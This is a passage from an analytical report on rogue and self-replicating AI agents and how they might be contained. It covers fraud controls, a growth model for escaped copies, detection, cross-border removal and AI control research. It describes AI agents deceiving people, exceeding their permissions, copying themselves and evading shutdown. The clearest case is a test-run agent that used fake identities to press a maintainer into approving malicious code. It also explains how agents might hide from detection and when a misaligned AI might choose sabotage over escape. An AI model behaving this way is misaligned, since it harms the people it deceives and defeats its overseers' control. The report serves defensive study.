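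American figures fit the same pattern. Between 2024 and 2025, reported losses from business email fraud rose by 10%, while losses from investment fraud, which mostly targets individuals, rose by 32%. Companies can require a second employee to approve a large payment, but a person investing their savings usually acts alone. The difference could have other causes, such as victims of investment fraud becoming more willing to report it.

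Name checks are a simpler control, in which a bank tells customers whether the payee name they entered matches the account. The largest British banks had to introduce these checks by June 2020, yet Financial IT's *Has Confirmation of Payee Reduced APP Fraud?* (2022) reports that authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which victims are tricked into sending money, rose by 40% in 2021, to more than £580 million. It might have risen even faster without the checks. Trustpair's *How Does Confirmation of Payee Help Protect People from App Scams* says they have reduced losses from some kinds of fraud by 20–40%, but Trustpair sells payment security and gives no source for the figure.

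A name check catches a false invoice that directs a supplier's payment to a stranger's account. It does not reveal the purpose of a payment, as Eftsure's *5 years in* points out, so it gives no warning when the victim already believes the stranger is the right person to pay. For a business, calling the supplier on a number already on file is more robust, because imitating the supplier's voice, even perfectly, would not help an AI answer that phone.

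Delaying a payment gives the victim time to reconsider and the bank time to investigate. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have good reason to suspect fraud. The Frontier Economics evaluation did not measure the effect of these delays, but American cases suggest that time matters. In August 2025, a homebuyer's stolen $449,000 was still in the receiving account when the FBI asked the bank to freeze it. Criminals are adapting by moving money faster. After taking over a victim's bank account, they may send 50 or more payments to different accounts at once, which an AI could also do easily.

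Banks and most large cryptocurrency exchanges must also check their customers' identities. These checks make it harder for an AI to open accounts in its own name, but nobody has a good measure of how much fraud they prevent. More than half of the losses in the FBI's 2025 figures involved cryptocurrency, so the checks still allow a lot of crime. They also hinder an AI less than a human thief, because an AI can spend stolen coins directly with any cloud company that accepts them, while a person usually has to turn them into ordinary money first.

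Warnings can work even after a fraud has begun. An FBI operation that looks for victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud contacted 3,780 people in 2025, and 78% of them did not know they were being defrauded. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million, though the figure depends on guesses about how much more they would have sent.

These controls reduce fraud but don't make it unprofitable. One average email fraud would pay for the 64 H100s for about three to four and a half weeks, so an AI that could carry out such frauds regularly could lose a fifth of its income and keep running. The controls are more likely to stop an AI that is just starting out, when it has no accounts and one frozen payment could leave it unable to pay for its next week of compute.

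### How persuasive AI is

Most fraud depends on getting somebody to act, so the persuasiveness of models also matters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments covering 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a human or an AI. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared in advance and stood to win up to £1,000.

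In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with an unrelated conversation, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence.

The advantage in the political conversations seems to come from how much AI can write. It sent replies of nearly 300 words almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Email fraud often consists of a few short messages that appear to come from a familiar person, so including many more facts would add little. The ability to write long replies quickly might help AI more in investment fraud, where the criminal talks to the victim for weeks.

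The effects also faded. After a median of 10 months, about 14% of the change in opinion remained, and the effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. This fading would offer little protection against fraud, because a victim may need to be convinced only long enough to make a payment. But we can't estimate from these experiments how many people would fall for an AI's fraud, because giving away part of an unexpected £1 is very different from sending a stranger one's savings, and the participants had volunteered for these conversations.

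Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether the listener felt deceived, which raises doubts about the common defense of teaching people to recognize lies. A rule that every change of bank details requires a phone call does not depend on anyone noticing that a message is false.

### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, during the AISI hacking tests described earlier, an AI agent tried to deceive a real person on its own initiative. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions in those tests to Claude Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Most came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent to solve its assigned hacking exercise.

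An AI agent proposed a malicious change to an open-source project. These projects accept code from strangers, but a maintainer, often a volunteer, reviews it first. The agent researched the maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When somebody questioned the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the change.

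The same effort included other forms of deception. The agent sent files and messages to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run its code. One recipient was suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment. Another agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with agents working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

The maintainer's refusal shows that ordinary code review can stop a current model even when it invents people to support its case. The maintainer needed no special knowledge of AI. But a single refusal is very weak evidence of how often review would work. By the usual statistical standard, it is compatible with any approval rate up to 95%. Even if only 5% of maintainers would approve such a change, an agent that approached 20 of them independently would have about a 64% chance of at least one approval.

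People have succeeded with the same tactic. Over more than two years, somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed its overworked maintainer to share control. He eventually did, and Jia Tan added a backdoor into other people's computers. An engineer discovered it in March 2024 only because he was investigating why some logins took half a second too long. The July agent acted over days, and a model that first spent months earning trust would be harder to refuse.

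AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several of the cases because it depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier. The setting also limits what we can learn from the incident about misaligned AI in the wild. Besides lacking the usual safeguards, the agents in some runs had a faulty prompt that led them to believe they could not solve the exercise within the rules. OpenAI adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the open internet. AISI is also unsure how far the agent understood that it was contacting real people, though none of this would have made the approach less deceptive for the maintainer.

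### Whether to give agents an identity

False identities would be less useful if people could tell whom or what they were dealing with. Ball proposes lasting identifiers for AI agents, so that self-sustaining agents that obey the law could register and trade openly. His main argument, in Hyperdimensional, is that a ban would leave crime as the only way for such agents to support themselves, much as bans on drugs have strengthened criminal markets. Registered agents would have a reason to obey the law, because they could lose their assets and their place in the legal economy if they committed a crime.

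Registered agents would still have fewer rights than people. Ball would restrict them from buying property and using physical machinery such as construction equipment. He also considers attaching the identifier to a whole family of models, so that if some agents committed crimes, every self-sustaining agent running the same model could be excluded. The AI systems that increasingly develop new models would then have a reason to make their successors behave well. But lawful agents would be penalized for crimes they had no part in, and a rival could get them excluded by committing crimes with the same model.

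One reason to keep self-sustaining agents out of the payment system is that a misaligned AI could buy chips with lawfully earned money, just as it could with stolen money. It could obey every rule while it saved up, and its clean record would help it rent more compute. Blacklisting works only after an offense, and an agent that can copy itself may be able to return under another identifier. A ban is also easier for a bank to apply, because the bank would only have to establish that no human was responsible for an account and wouldn't have to judge the agent's intentions.

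The comparison with drugs also has a weakness. Drug bans create criminal markets because buyers cannot get the product legally, but someone who wants an AI to write a report can already buy that service from an ordinary company. A ban on self-sustaining agents therefore might not create many customers for illegal ones. It could still push the agents toward theft, which needs no customers. The size of that effect would depend on whether the agents could support themselves legally without the ban, and Ball is very unsure how much crime to expect from them.

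Registering AI agents and excluding them depend on the same identity checks, because an agent that intends to commit fraud will claim to be human under either policy. Both policies fail if cloud companies accept anonymous cryptocurrency. Registration has an advantage if many agents would take honest income as readily as criminal income, and exclusion has one if the main danger is an agent that behaves well until it has enough resources to stop doing so.

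Privacy is the main objection to building the checks. A system cannot reliably identify agents unless people can prove they are human, and Ball accepts that human users would need unique identifiers too. A government or company with access to the records could follow a person's purchases and contacts, and people without official documents might lose access to basic services. Ball would therefore protect anonymous speech by letting social media users prove they are human without revealing who they are. Anyone renting large amounts of compute or ordering synthetic DNA would still have to identify themselves.

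Anonymous proof of this kind is technically possible, but people could still lend or sell theirs. The helpers who keep laptops running for North Korean workers already provide a similar service, and an AI with money could pay for the same help.

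## Whether escaped copies grow or are shut down

An AI that has money, chips and a few human helpers can set up more copies of itself. Meanwhile, cloud companies close accounts, banks freeze funds and server owners discover intruders. The number of copies rises or falls depending on whether the AI sets up new copies faster than existing ones are shut down.

### A model of growth

The spread threshold described earlier applies to copies that break into computers. For copies that pay for their computers, a simple model of monthly growth is

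$$g = \frac{s}{c} - d$$

Here $s$ is the amount each copy spends on expansion per month, out of what it earns beyond its running costs, $c$ is the cost of adding a copy, and $d$ is the monthly removal rate. If copies last two months on average before being shut down, $d$ is 1/2.

Suppose each copy runs on two H100s that together rent for $6 an hour, or $4,320 in a 30-day month. It earns $12 an hour, or $8,640 a month, leaving a surplus of $4,320. A new copy needs two months to open accounts and find work, so adding one costs $8,640 in rent. The income and the waiting time are invented. $s/c$ is then 0.5, so two copies can pay for one new copy each month. The population shrinks only if copies last less than two months on average. If they last four months, the growth rate is 0.25 a month and the population doubles about every 2.8 months. The formula ignores the two-month wait, so real growth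 would be somewhat slower.

Each ordinary defense changes one of these terms. Fraud controls and frozen payments lower $s$. Identity checks raise $c$, because every new account takes more time, forged documents or human help. Patching also raises $c$ for an AI that would otherwise put its new copies on hijacked machines. Detection, account closures and server takedowns raise $d$. A higher rental price both lowers $s$ and raises $c$. If the rent in the example rose from $6 an hour to $8, $s/c$ would fall by half, to 0.25.

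Growth also slows if AI labor becomes cheaper. Competing lawful companies will tend to sell AI work for little more than it costs to run the model. An escaped AI would have to match their prices while also paying for middlemen and lost accounts. If its income fell from $12 an hour to $9, its surplus would halve, and copies would have to last four months instead of two. At $6 an hour it could not grow at all. Cheaper chips would offset this, and if wages and rents both halved, $s/c$ would stay the same. Income from fraud depends less on the price of labor, but many copies would have to compete for the same victims.

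Luck matters while there are only a few copies. If each copy multiplies and disappears at random at these average rates, and $s/c$ is larger than $d$, a population of $n$ copies eventually dies out with probability

$$P = \left(\frac{d}{s/c}\right)^n$$

When copies last four months in the example, a single copy's line dies out half the time, but a population of ten dies out only about 0.1% of the time. Finding the first copy therefore matters far more than finding the hundredth. The formula assumes that copies disappear independently, but ten copies that share one cloud account are closer to a single copy, since the cloud company could remove them all at once.

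### METR's rogue replication threat model

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes, METR, 2024) describes how such a population might become large. A model first gets outside anyone's control through theft, open release or its own escape. It then earns money, buys compute, sets up more copies and avoids attempts to shut them down. Once there are enough copies, they can do serious damage. The analysis found no decisive barrier to this. Its boldest claim is that agents could spread across many hidden clusters of chips that would be impractical for authorities to shut down.

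METR's researchers disagreed about whether rogue agents would be likely to reach the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. Renting that many would cost between $219 million and $350 million a year at the prices given earlier. METR's figure of 5% of the proceeds of business email fraud, about $152 million a year on the FBI's latest figures, would rent roughly 4,300 to 6,900. Starting from ten copies with two H100s each, a population growing at a rate of 0.5 a month would need about a year to reach 10,000 H100s, and one growing at 0.25 would need about two. The AI would have to keep finding new income throughout without provoking a response it could not survive.

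Evidence from 2026 suggests that escaped copies could easily get small amounts of compute but would find it harder to make money than METR assumed, at least through lawful work. Some suppliers rent out servers without an identity check, and Palisade's agents took about an hour to make each copy of themselves on weakly protected machines. Claude Opus 4.7 earned nothing in METR's own four-day trials. No model is publicly known to have copied its own weights out of its developer's systems, though an open-weight model would not need to.

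Evidence is mixed on whether escaped copies can avoid shutdown. METR found in spring 2026 that agents were poor at hiding from investigators, but people have been slow to notice agents that barely hid. enikos.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη αρχίζει να ξεφεύγει από τον ανθρώπινο έλεγχο*, a Greek summary of a New York Times analysis, reports that OpenAI's agents had been on the abandoned German wiki since May. Outside researchers made this public only after the attack on Hugging Face. One of them, Sydney von Arx, thinks there may be similar cases nobody has found.

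If METR is right about hidden clusters, a high average removal rate could be misleading. Suppose 90% of copies last two weeks and the other 10%, which are better hidden, last ten months. The average removal rate is then about 1.8 a month, far above the 0.5 needed to shrink the population in the example. The poorly hidden copies soon disappear, but the well-hidden ones have a removal rate of only 0.1, so their population keeps growing at 0.4 a month as long as the new copies hide equally well.

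However, hiding would slow the copies' growth, because a large model runs slowly on scattered machines with ordinary internet connections and an agent that avoids attention has to turn down some work. If hiding cut $s/c$ to 0.25, the hidden copies would grow at 0.15 a month and take almost three and a half years to get from ten copies to 10,000 H100s.

Payments are also harder to hide than machines, because clients, fraud victims and banks all see them. In the example, rent takes half of each copy's income, so a bank that intercepted the other half would stop the growth without anyone finding the copies. Even if METR is right that the clusters are impractical to find, it might still be possible to contain the population.

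METR nonetheless gave rogue replication lower priority than some other threats, and its Frontier Risk Report concentrated on agents inside AI companies. The difference in scale is a good reason for this focus. In 2024, xAI built a datacenter with 100,000 H100s, ten times the number that METR's researchers disagreed about. An AI that took over a modest part of such a datacenter could start with more compute than an escaped population might gain in two years. Human criminals, who already have bank accounts, can also do many of the same kinds of damage with the same models.

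### Tests of self-replication

RepliBench, which AISI published in April 2025, has 86 tasks in 20 groups and divides self-replication into four parts: getting resources, copying weights out, setting up the copy on new hardware, and keeping it running for a long time. Models from early 2025 could rent cloud servers and copy weights past simple security measures, but they struggled to set up lasting deployments. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result falls from the 15 groups mentioned earlier to 9 if only the hardest version of each group is counted.

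AISI's December 2025 review of trends reported that success on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. AISI still thought models were unlikely to self-replicate in the real world, because the tests used simplified settings and covered the necessary skills separately. For example, a model that succeeded 60% of the time at each of four independent stages would complete all four only about 13% of the time. At 95% per stage, it would complete them about 81% of the time. Being able to retry failed stages would raise both figures.

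Palisade's 2026 study went further by having agents break in and set up a copy in a single run. But neither Palisade nor AISI measured how long copies survive when people are looking for them. The growth model depends heavily on the removal rate, which is still a guess.

### Noticing the copies

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has published two reports on defending against autonomous hackers. One, *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (March 2026), covers AI systems that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight, at the level of a sophisticated criminal group. It suggests 2028–2030 as a reasonable guess for when such systems will become feasible, if earlier trends continue.

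Governments and criminals would have a reason to make these agents self-sufficient, because an operator who sets up servers for an agent, or restores it after a shutdown, leaves evidence for investigators. An agent that does this work itself protects its operator but is harder for the operator to stop if something goes wrong. IAPS does not expect early systems to escape their operators permanently, since they would have to support themselves, stay focused on their own aims and resist several parties trying to shut them down. But it warns that the change to self-sustaining systems may be hard to predict.

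The report groups countermeasures into four layers: delaying the spread of dangerous capabilities, for example by protecting weights; defending targets by making them harder to attack; detecting hostile agents; and disrupting those agents by cutting off their compute, money and network connections. In the growth model, defending mostly lowers $s/c$, while detecting and disrupting raise $d$. Delaying gives defenders time to prepare before a capable model gets out. IAPS calls its countermeasures illustrative starting points, and nobody has yet shown how well most of them work against autonomous agents.

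Mittelsteadt and colleagues use the same four layers in their May 2026 report but argue that detection should come first because the other measures depend on it. For example, a cloud company cannot close a rogue agent's account until it knows which account that is. Several organizations could notice different signs of a copy.

| Possible sign | Who might see it | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
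| A very large file arriving on a new machine | Server owner, cloud company | Isolate the machine and save its records |
| GPUs running at full load for no known reason | Server owner, cloud company | Stop the program or close the account |
| Many accounts with one source of money | Bank, cryptocurrency exchange, cloud company | Freeze funds and check the other accounts |
| Strange use of a commercial model | AI developer | Cancel the key and warn its owner |
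| Messages passing between agents | Website or network operator | Save the messages and block the senders |

All of these signs also have innocent explanations, and false alarms could overwhelm the people who check them. Suppose rogue copies account for 100 of a million GPU rentals. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Investigators would have to examine more than a hundred customers to find each rogue copy. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend using AI to sort and interpret alarms, which would reduce the investigators' work.

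Autonomous agents may also leave fewer consistent signs than older malicious software. In June 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team documented a program used by Russian state hackers that got its commands from a language model as it ran. Security software often looks for known malicious code, and a program like this can produce new code each time. An agent can also keep its activity below the level that triggers alarms, or resemble the legitimate agents a company already uses. If it divides its work among models from several developers, each developer sees only a small and perhaps harmless-looking part.

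Honeypots for AI agents would reduce false alarms. A honeypot is a decoy computer with no real function, so anyone who tries to break into it is at least suspicious. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments and charities to fund decoys designed to attract AI agents, partly because defenders know little about how such agents behave outside tests. A capable agent might learn to recognize the decoys, but checking each target for signs of a trap would still slow it down.

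They also propose lasting identifiers for agents that deal with power companies, hospitals and other critical services. Unlike Ball's scheme, this would begin with a small group of organizations that have a strong reason to know who is connecting to them. A rogue agent could steal an identifier, but its activity would be attached to a credential the real owner could cancel.

### Removing copies across borders

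A population of escaped copies spread over many countries and companies could survive if each country or company removed only the copies it found itself. For example, one cloud company may know which payment account an agent used, while another hosts five more agents paid for from the same account. Unless the two companies compare records, the second may see nothing unusual.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange where AI developers, cloud companies and others would pool such information and coordinate their responses. They model it on the Global Signal Exchange, which shares information about online fraud. They also want a standard format for alerts so that companies can act on them quickly. In July 2026, Hugging Face announced its break-in three days before OpenAI noticed the activity that led it to its own agents. A working exchange might have shortened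 that delay if OpenAI had recognized that its earlier warnings were worth sharing.

Governments and companies have begun to discuss arrangements of this kind, but they have not yet produced a system that could find and remove copies across borders within hours. AI Central's *Agents Attack* reports that in August 2026 more than 120 technology organizations proposed a shared mechanism for tracking and reporting rogue agents. According to Kurir's *Zašto su AI agenti opasniji od običnih četbotova*, an American government task force met in November to discuss how companies should report AI-related attacks, especially at banks, energy companies and emergency services. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called for the EU to monitor autonomous agents in real time and depend less on American models.

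International cooperation can remove a network of hijacked machines, but perhaps only for a while. In January 2021 police from eight countries seized control of the central servers behind Emotet, one of the largest criminal botnets, but by November criminals were rebuilding it. A population of AI agents might have no central servers for police to target, and it could start rebuilding at once from any copy they missed.

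The speed of a response depends partly on institutions that already exist. In November 1988 the Morris worm infected about a tenth of the computers on the internet within a day. No organization existed to coordinate a response, and DARPA, the American defense research agency, funded one only afterward. The internet then had tens of thousands of machines, and many administrators knew one another. Formal requests for evidence between countries can now take months.

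Governments have much more direct power over models that are still on a developer's computers than over escaped copies. AI Central reports that on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, then lifted the order 18 days later. To disable an escaped model, a government would have to find every machine running it and persuade or compel each owner to act.

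### RAND's exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four exercises in which RAND tested how American leaders might respond to a large escape. In each run of the "Robot Insurgency" scenario, 10 to 16 people with relevant experience played the senior officials who advise the president on national security. The two-hour exercise began with a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents had spread through computer networks worldwide, and nobody knew their goals.

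The first difficulty was working out who was behind the attack. Players favored incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A threat of retaliation might restrain a government but would not stop an AI, and threatening China by mistake could start a second crisis. Cooperation with China might be essential if the same agents were attacking both countries.

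The players also lacked the means to analyze an unfamiliar AI quickly. Most people with the necessary skills work for private companies, and the government would need information from the owners of the affected networks to know what the agents were doing. Many players thought that important infrastructure might already be fatally compromised, and wanted secure communications and backup systems that would survive. They also wanted a plan to identify, track and shut down compromised systems, but believed the United States had neither thought through such a plan nor built the capabilities it would need.

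Many players concluded that an effective response might be nearly impossible. This is weaker evidence about real escapes than it may appear, because the scenario began after the agents had already spread very widely and included no earlier stage at which a cloud company could close the first few accounts. The exercises are more useful as a test of preparation, and several of the gaps players identified would also matter in a smaller incident.

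Technical failures have already led to mistaken suspicions about AI. In November 2026, separate failures disrupted Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration. IBTimes UK reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on television that a contact in the technology industry suspected a superintelligence. He also said he was 98% certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. Investigations pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. In a real escape, officials might make the opposite mistake and treat the first signs as ordinary faults.

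### Shutting down networks

In a separate RAND study, Vermeer, who co-wrote the report on the exercises, examined more drastic ways to counter a rogue AI that had spread around the world. He considered only options that the United States could in theory carry out alone, at short notice and with global reach: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and AI tools built to fight the rogue AI.

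An electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the earth can damage electronics over a huge area. In 1962 an American test about 250 miles above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii. Setting off such an explosion against a rogue AI would also damage power grids and hospitals, and another nuclear power might mistake it for an attack. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) lists nuclear retaliation among the risks Vermeer identified and reports his conclusion that none of the three options was reliable.

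An internet shutdown would cut copies off from one another and from their income. But according to 112.ua, the internet's many cables and built-in redundancy could make a shutdown practically impossible. Operators could instead interfere with the protocols that carry traffic between networks, but this could also hinder defenders, who use the same networks to coordinate and distribute patches. Copies on disconnected machines could keep running, or restart once the connection returned.

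Specialized AI tools would do less damage at first, but they would have to enter other people's computers to find and remove the rogue copies. Tools that could spread and act on their own might also escape control.

These options are for when ordinary removal has already failed. Shutting down one datacenter or a company's network is much less disruptive than any of them, and Vermeer left such localized measures out of his study. Localized measures are also much more likely to work while a roughly human-level AI still has only a few dozen copies.

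### Hayum's report on sovereign agents

In a November 2026 report for the Center for a New American Security, Ben Hayum argued that the United States should prepare for "sovereign agents", which pursue their own survival indefinitely without human oversight. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) summarizes his concern as agents that never stop. Hayum distinguishes them from the "persistent agents" that broke out of tests in the summer. The attack on Hugging Face wound down after many of the agents' runs ended, but a sovereign agent would keep running.

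According to the Romanian news site Digi24, Hayum thinks such an agent could arise in three ways: somebody could tell it to survive, it could receive a task so long or difficult that it never finishes, or it could conclude that surviving is the best way to complete some other task. Only the last requires the agent to adopt survival as a goal on its own. Hayum cites the Conway platform as evidence that people are already trying to build self-sustaining agents.

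He warns that if sovereign agents built resilient, decentralized and untraceable infrastructure, there would be no way left to shut them down. Increasingly intelligent agents could then become permanent actors in society, attack critical infrastructure and train more capable successors. This is close to METR's argument about hidden clusters and depends on the same doubtful step. The step is doubtful because agents that run on rented machines and need regular income must keep dealing with companies that could expose them. The argument is stronger for agents that own their chips or have enough savings to go a long time without income.

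Hayum's eight recommendations include having developers and government agencies test for sovereign agents, and building secure environments to study how the agents behave. He calls for a joint government-industry group, and for new laws to strengthen identity checks, cybersecurity and payment systems. He also wants the United States to lead international efforts to restrict the release of open-weight models and to make people who launch sovereign agents liable for the harm they cause. Because prevention may fail, he says the country must also limit the damage such agents could do.

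Testing and secure environments would be useful even if sovereign agents were rare, because they could provide missing data on how long copies last and what reveals them. Restricting open-weight models is more contentious. It could delay the spread of new capabilities, but it would require cooperation from China, where companies release many of the strongest open-weight models. It could also deprive defenders of tools like the open-weight model that Hugging Face used to investigate the July attack.

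Liability might deter the well-resourced people Ball met who intend to release swarms of agents. It would do less to deter someone who launched an agent anonymously from a country that did not enforce the rule. If a model escaped on its own, a court would have to decide whether its developer had launched it.

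## How hardening relates to AI control research

Banks, cloud companies and the owners of ordinary servers run most of the defenses described so far. AI control research mainly studies what AI developers can do to keep AI use safe even if the AI is misaligned and tries to defeat their safety measures. The better these measures work, the less often outside defenses have to cope with an escaped AI. But an AI could also do great harm without escaping, and outsiders might then have no chance to respond.

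### What AI control aims to do

Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (2024) distinguishes alignment work, which is meant to ensure that a model is not secretly working against its developer, from control work, which is meant to ensure that the model would fail even if it were. If a developer does both, a hostile model can cause a catastrophe only when both efforts have failed.

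Employers already treat human staff much the same way. A large company cannot prove that none of its employees works for a spy agency, so it limits the damage any one of them could do.

Control is also easier to test than alignment, because it depends on what a model can do rather than on its aims, which a model could hide by behaving well in tests. A developer can ask a team of experts to take the model's side and look for ways to cause serious harm despite the safeguards. If the team has more time and information than the model would have and still finds nothing, the model would probably fail too. If the exercise suggested that a hostile model had less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, Redwood Research would put the real figure at more like 5% to 20%, because the exercise could be flawed.

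Redwood counts catching the model as a success, reasoning that clear proof of a hostile model would make people much more willing to shut it down until they had a credible solution.

Control research usually concerns AI of limited capability because it relies on people, and on weaker AI models that the developer has more reason to trust, to check the model's work. If a model becomes far more capable than these checkers, they can no longer tell whether its actions are safe. Redwood therefore focuses on the first models useful enough to reduce the risk from later ones, for example by speeding up safety research. The period when those first models are in use largely coincides with the early window.

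### Combining the two layers

Suppose an AI can cause a catastrophe either from inside its developer or after escaping, but not both. The total risk is then

$$\text{risk} = I + E \times S$$

Here $I$ is the chance of a catastrophe from inside, where outsiders' defenses have no effect, $E$ is the chance of an escape, and $S$ is the chance that an escaped AI causes a catastrophe. The values below are invented.

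| Situation | $I$ | $E$ | $S$ | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 10% | 50% | 7% |
| Hardening halves success outside | 2% | 10% | 25% | 4.5% |
| Control halves escapes only | 2% | 5% | 50% | 4.5% |
| Control halves escapes and the inside risk | 1% | 5% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Both layers improve | 1% | 5% | 25% | 2.25% |
| Perfect defenses outside | 2% | 10% | 0% | 2% |

Control can lower two of the three terms, because monitoring that detects an escape attempt may also detect sabotage. Hardening lowers only $S$, so even perfect hardening cannot bring the total below 2%.

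Each layer also becomes less valuable as the other improves. Halving $S$ lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points when the chance of escape is 10%, but by only 0.25 points when it is 1%. If every developer were very careful, there would be much less reason to spend money on hardening against escaped AI.

However, not every developer is careful. Suppose four developers each have a 2% chance of losing a model, and a fifth, which uses no control measures, has a 40% chance. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one model escapes is about 45%. Halving the risk at all four careful developers would lower that only to about 42%. Hardening would limit what an escaped model could do, whichever developer lost it. It also applies to open-weight models.

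Stopping an AI before it escapes also limits its practice at defeating safeguards, a benefit the formula omits. While the AI is still on the developer's systems, one failed attempt may expose it. Escaped copies could fail at one bank and try another, and those not caught could learn from the failures.

### Catastrophes that start inside the developer

Anthropic has published a list of eight ways in which sabotage by its models could lead to a later catastrophe. METR (2026) gives all eight in its review of the company's report on Claude Opus 4.6, and only one, self-exfiltration, requires the model to copy itself out of the company's systems. Four concern AI development: doing deliberately poor work across safety research, sabotaging particular safety projects, hiding flaws in code to help future misaligned models, and tampering with those models' training data. Another is a lasting rogue deployment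 on the company's machines. The last two are sabotaging research at other large AI developers and sabotaging decisions in major governments. Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview has separate sections on six of these routes, and self-exfiltration is again the only one that involves the model leaving.

Research sabotage is dangerous because developers increasingly use AI to build and test new AI models. If a model distorts the results of a safety test, its developer may release a dangerous successor believing it is safe. Banks and cloud companies would see nothing unusual before that release.

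Most ways in which a roughly human-level AI could cause a catastrophe require many actions, but sabotaging a successor's alignment may require very few. In a 2024 post for Redwood Research, Shlegeris called such sabotage the most compelling exception he had heard.

A rogue internal deployment would need more actions, but the developer would supply the chips. Buck Shlegeris suspected in 2024 that such deployments might be a bigger problem than escapes, since simple limits on outgoing data could make weights hard to steal. He later repeated that they were probably more important than self-exfiltration when a company uses possibly misaligned agents for its own work. If he is right, the example may understate $I$. With $I$ at 10%, the total risk would be 15%, and halving the AI's chance of success outside the company would lower it only to 12.5%.

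The line between inside and outside is blurry, because outside defenses can limit the harm from an AI that never leaves its developer's computers. A government that has a human analyst check such an AI's briefing is better protected against sabotaged decisions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running at OpenAI, but they still had to get past Hugging Face's defenses. The $I$ in the formula covers only the harm that outsiders have no opportunity to stop.

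### Whether a model that cannot survive alone is safe

Evaluators can test whether a model could keep itself running without human help. Participants in the forum discussion about rogue agents debated whether a model that fails such a test can be considered safe.

If a model fails a test of whether it could survive outside its developer's control, it presumably can't cause a catastrophe either, because that would take more skill. One participant guessed that surviving would take the skills of a decent but not amazing software engineer. Seizing power or causing mass casualties would probably take expert or superhuman abilities, such as exceptional skill at hacking. Passing the test would show much less, because a model could be able to support itself financially and still be far from able to cause a catastrophe.

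Another participant replied that an AI inside a developer may not need to survive on its own, because the company already gives it computing power, credentials and access to important work. It might sabotage a safety experiment even if it could never open a bank account. The participant who had proposed the test agreed, and limited his claim to the danger from agents operating independently.

METR's findings from 2026 support that narrower claim. METR judged that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments inside the organizations that develop them, even though Claude Opus 4.7 earned nothing in its business trials. The order of difficulty is also less reliable than it sounds, because AI abilities are uneven. A model as good at attacking networks as Claude Mythos Preview could be dangerous even if it were bad at finding customers.

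A survival test measures the model's surroundings as well as the model. A model that passes might fail if cloud companies tightened their identity checks, and might pass again if they relaxed them. A developer that cites a model's failure on the test as evidence of safety is therefore relying partly on other companies' defenses.

Escaped agents' survival could matter even if they did little direct damage. They would have far less compute than the leading developers and would normally fall behind. But if governments and companies agreed to slow AI development because of the risks, the escaped agents could keep improving themselves and catch up. One participant guessed that powerful AIs at large would make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work. Hardening would then help keep a slowdown possible.

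### An AI that expects to fail outside

Hardening might change what a misaligned AI does. If the AI expects banks and cloud companies to shut it down quickly, it may stay where it is and sabotage research, or wait for a better opportunity.

The calculation can include this choice. Suppose the AI gets an opportunity to escape 10% of the time, and each time could instead stay and attempt sabotage with a 40% chance of success. Before hardening, it prefers to escape, because an escaped AI succeeds 50% of the time. Hardening cuts that to 25%, so the AI chooses sabotage. The total risk is then 2% + 10% × 40% = 6%, compared with 7% before hardening and the 4.5% predicted by the simple formula. The switch to sabotage therefore removes three-fifths of the predicted reduction in risk.

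Hardening would not raise the risk in this example if the AI judged its chances correctly, because it would already have chosen sabotage if sabotage were more likely to work than escape. The risk could rise above 7% only if the AI had been overconfident about escaping and hardening led it to a better plan. Better control inside the developer would recover the lost benefit by making sabotage less likely to succeed too.

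Waiting is harder to assess. The developer gets more time to discover the problem and may retrain or replace the model before it acts. But a model that waits produces no evidence of misalignment in the meantime and might use the time to influence its successors. An AI that is likely to be replaced soon has less reason to wait.

All of this assumes an AI that plans for its long-term future. The July agents were pursuing a test score, and being unable to pay rent a month later would have done little to deter them. Hardening can still stop agents like these from succeeding, but it may not affect whether they try.

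### Whether prevention removes useful warnings

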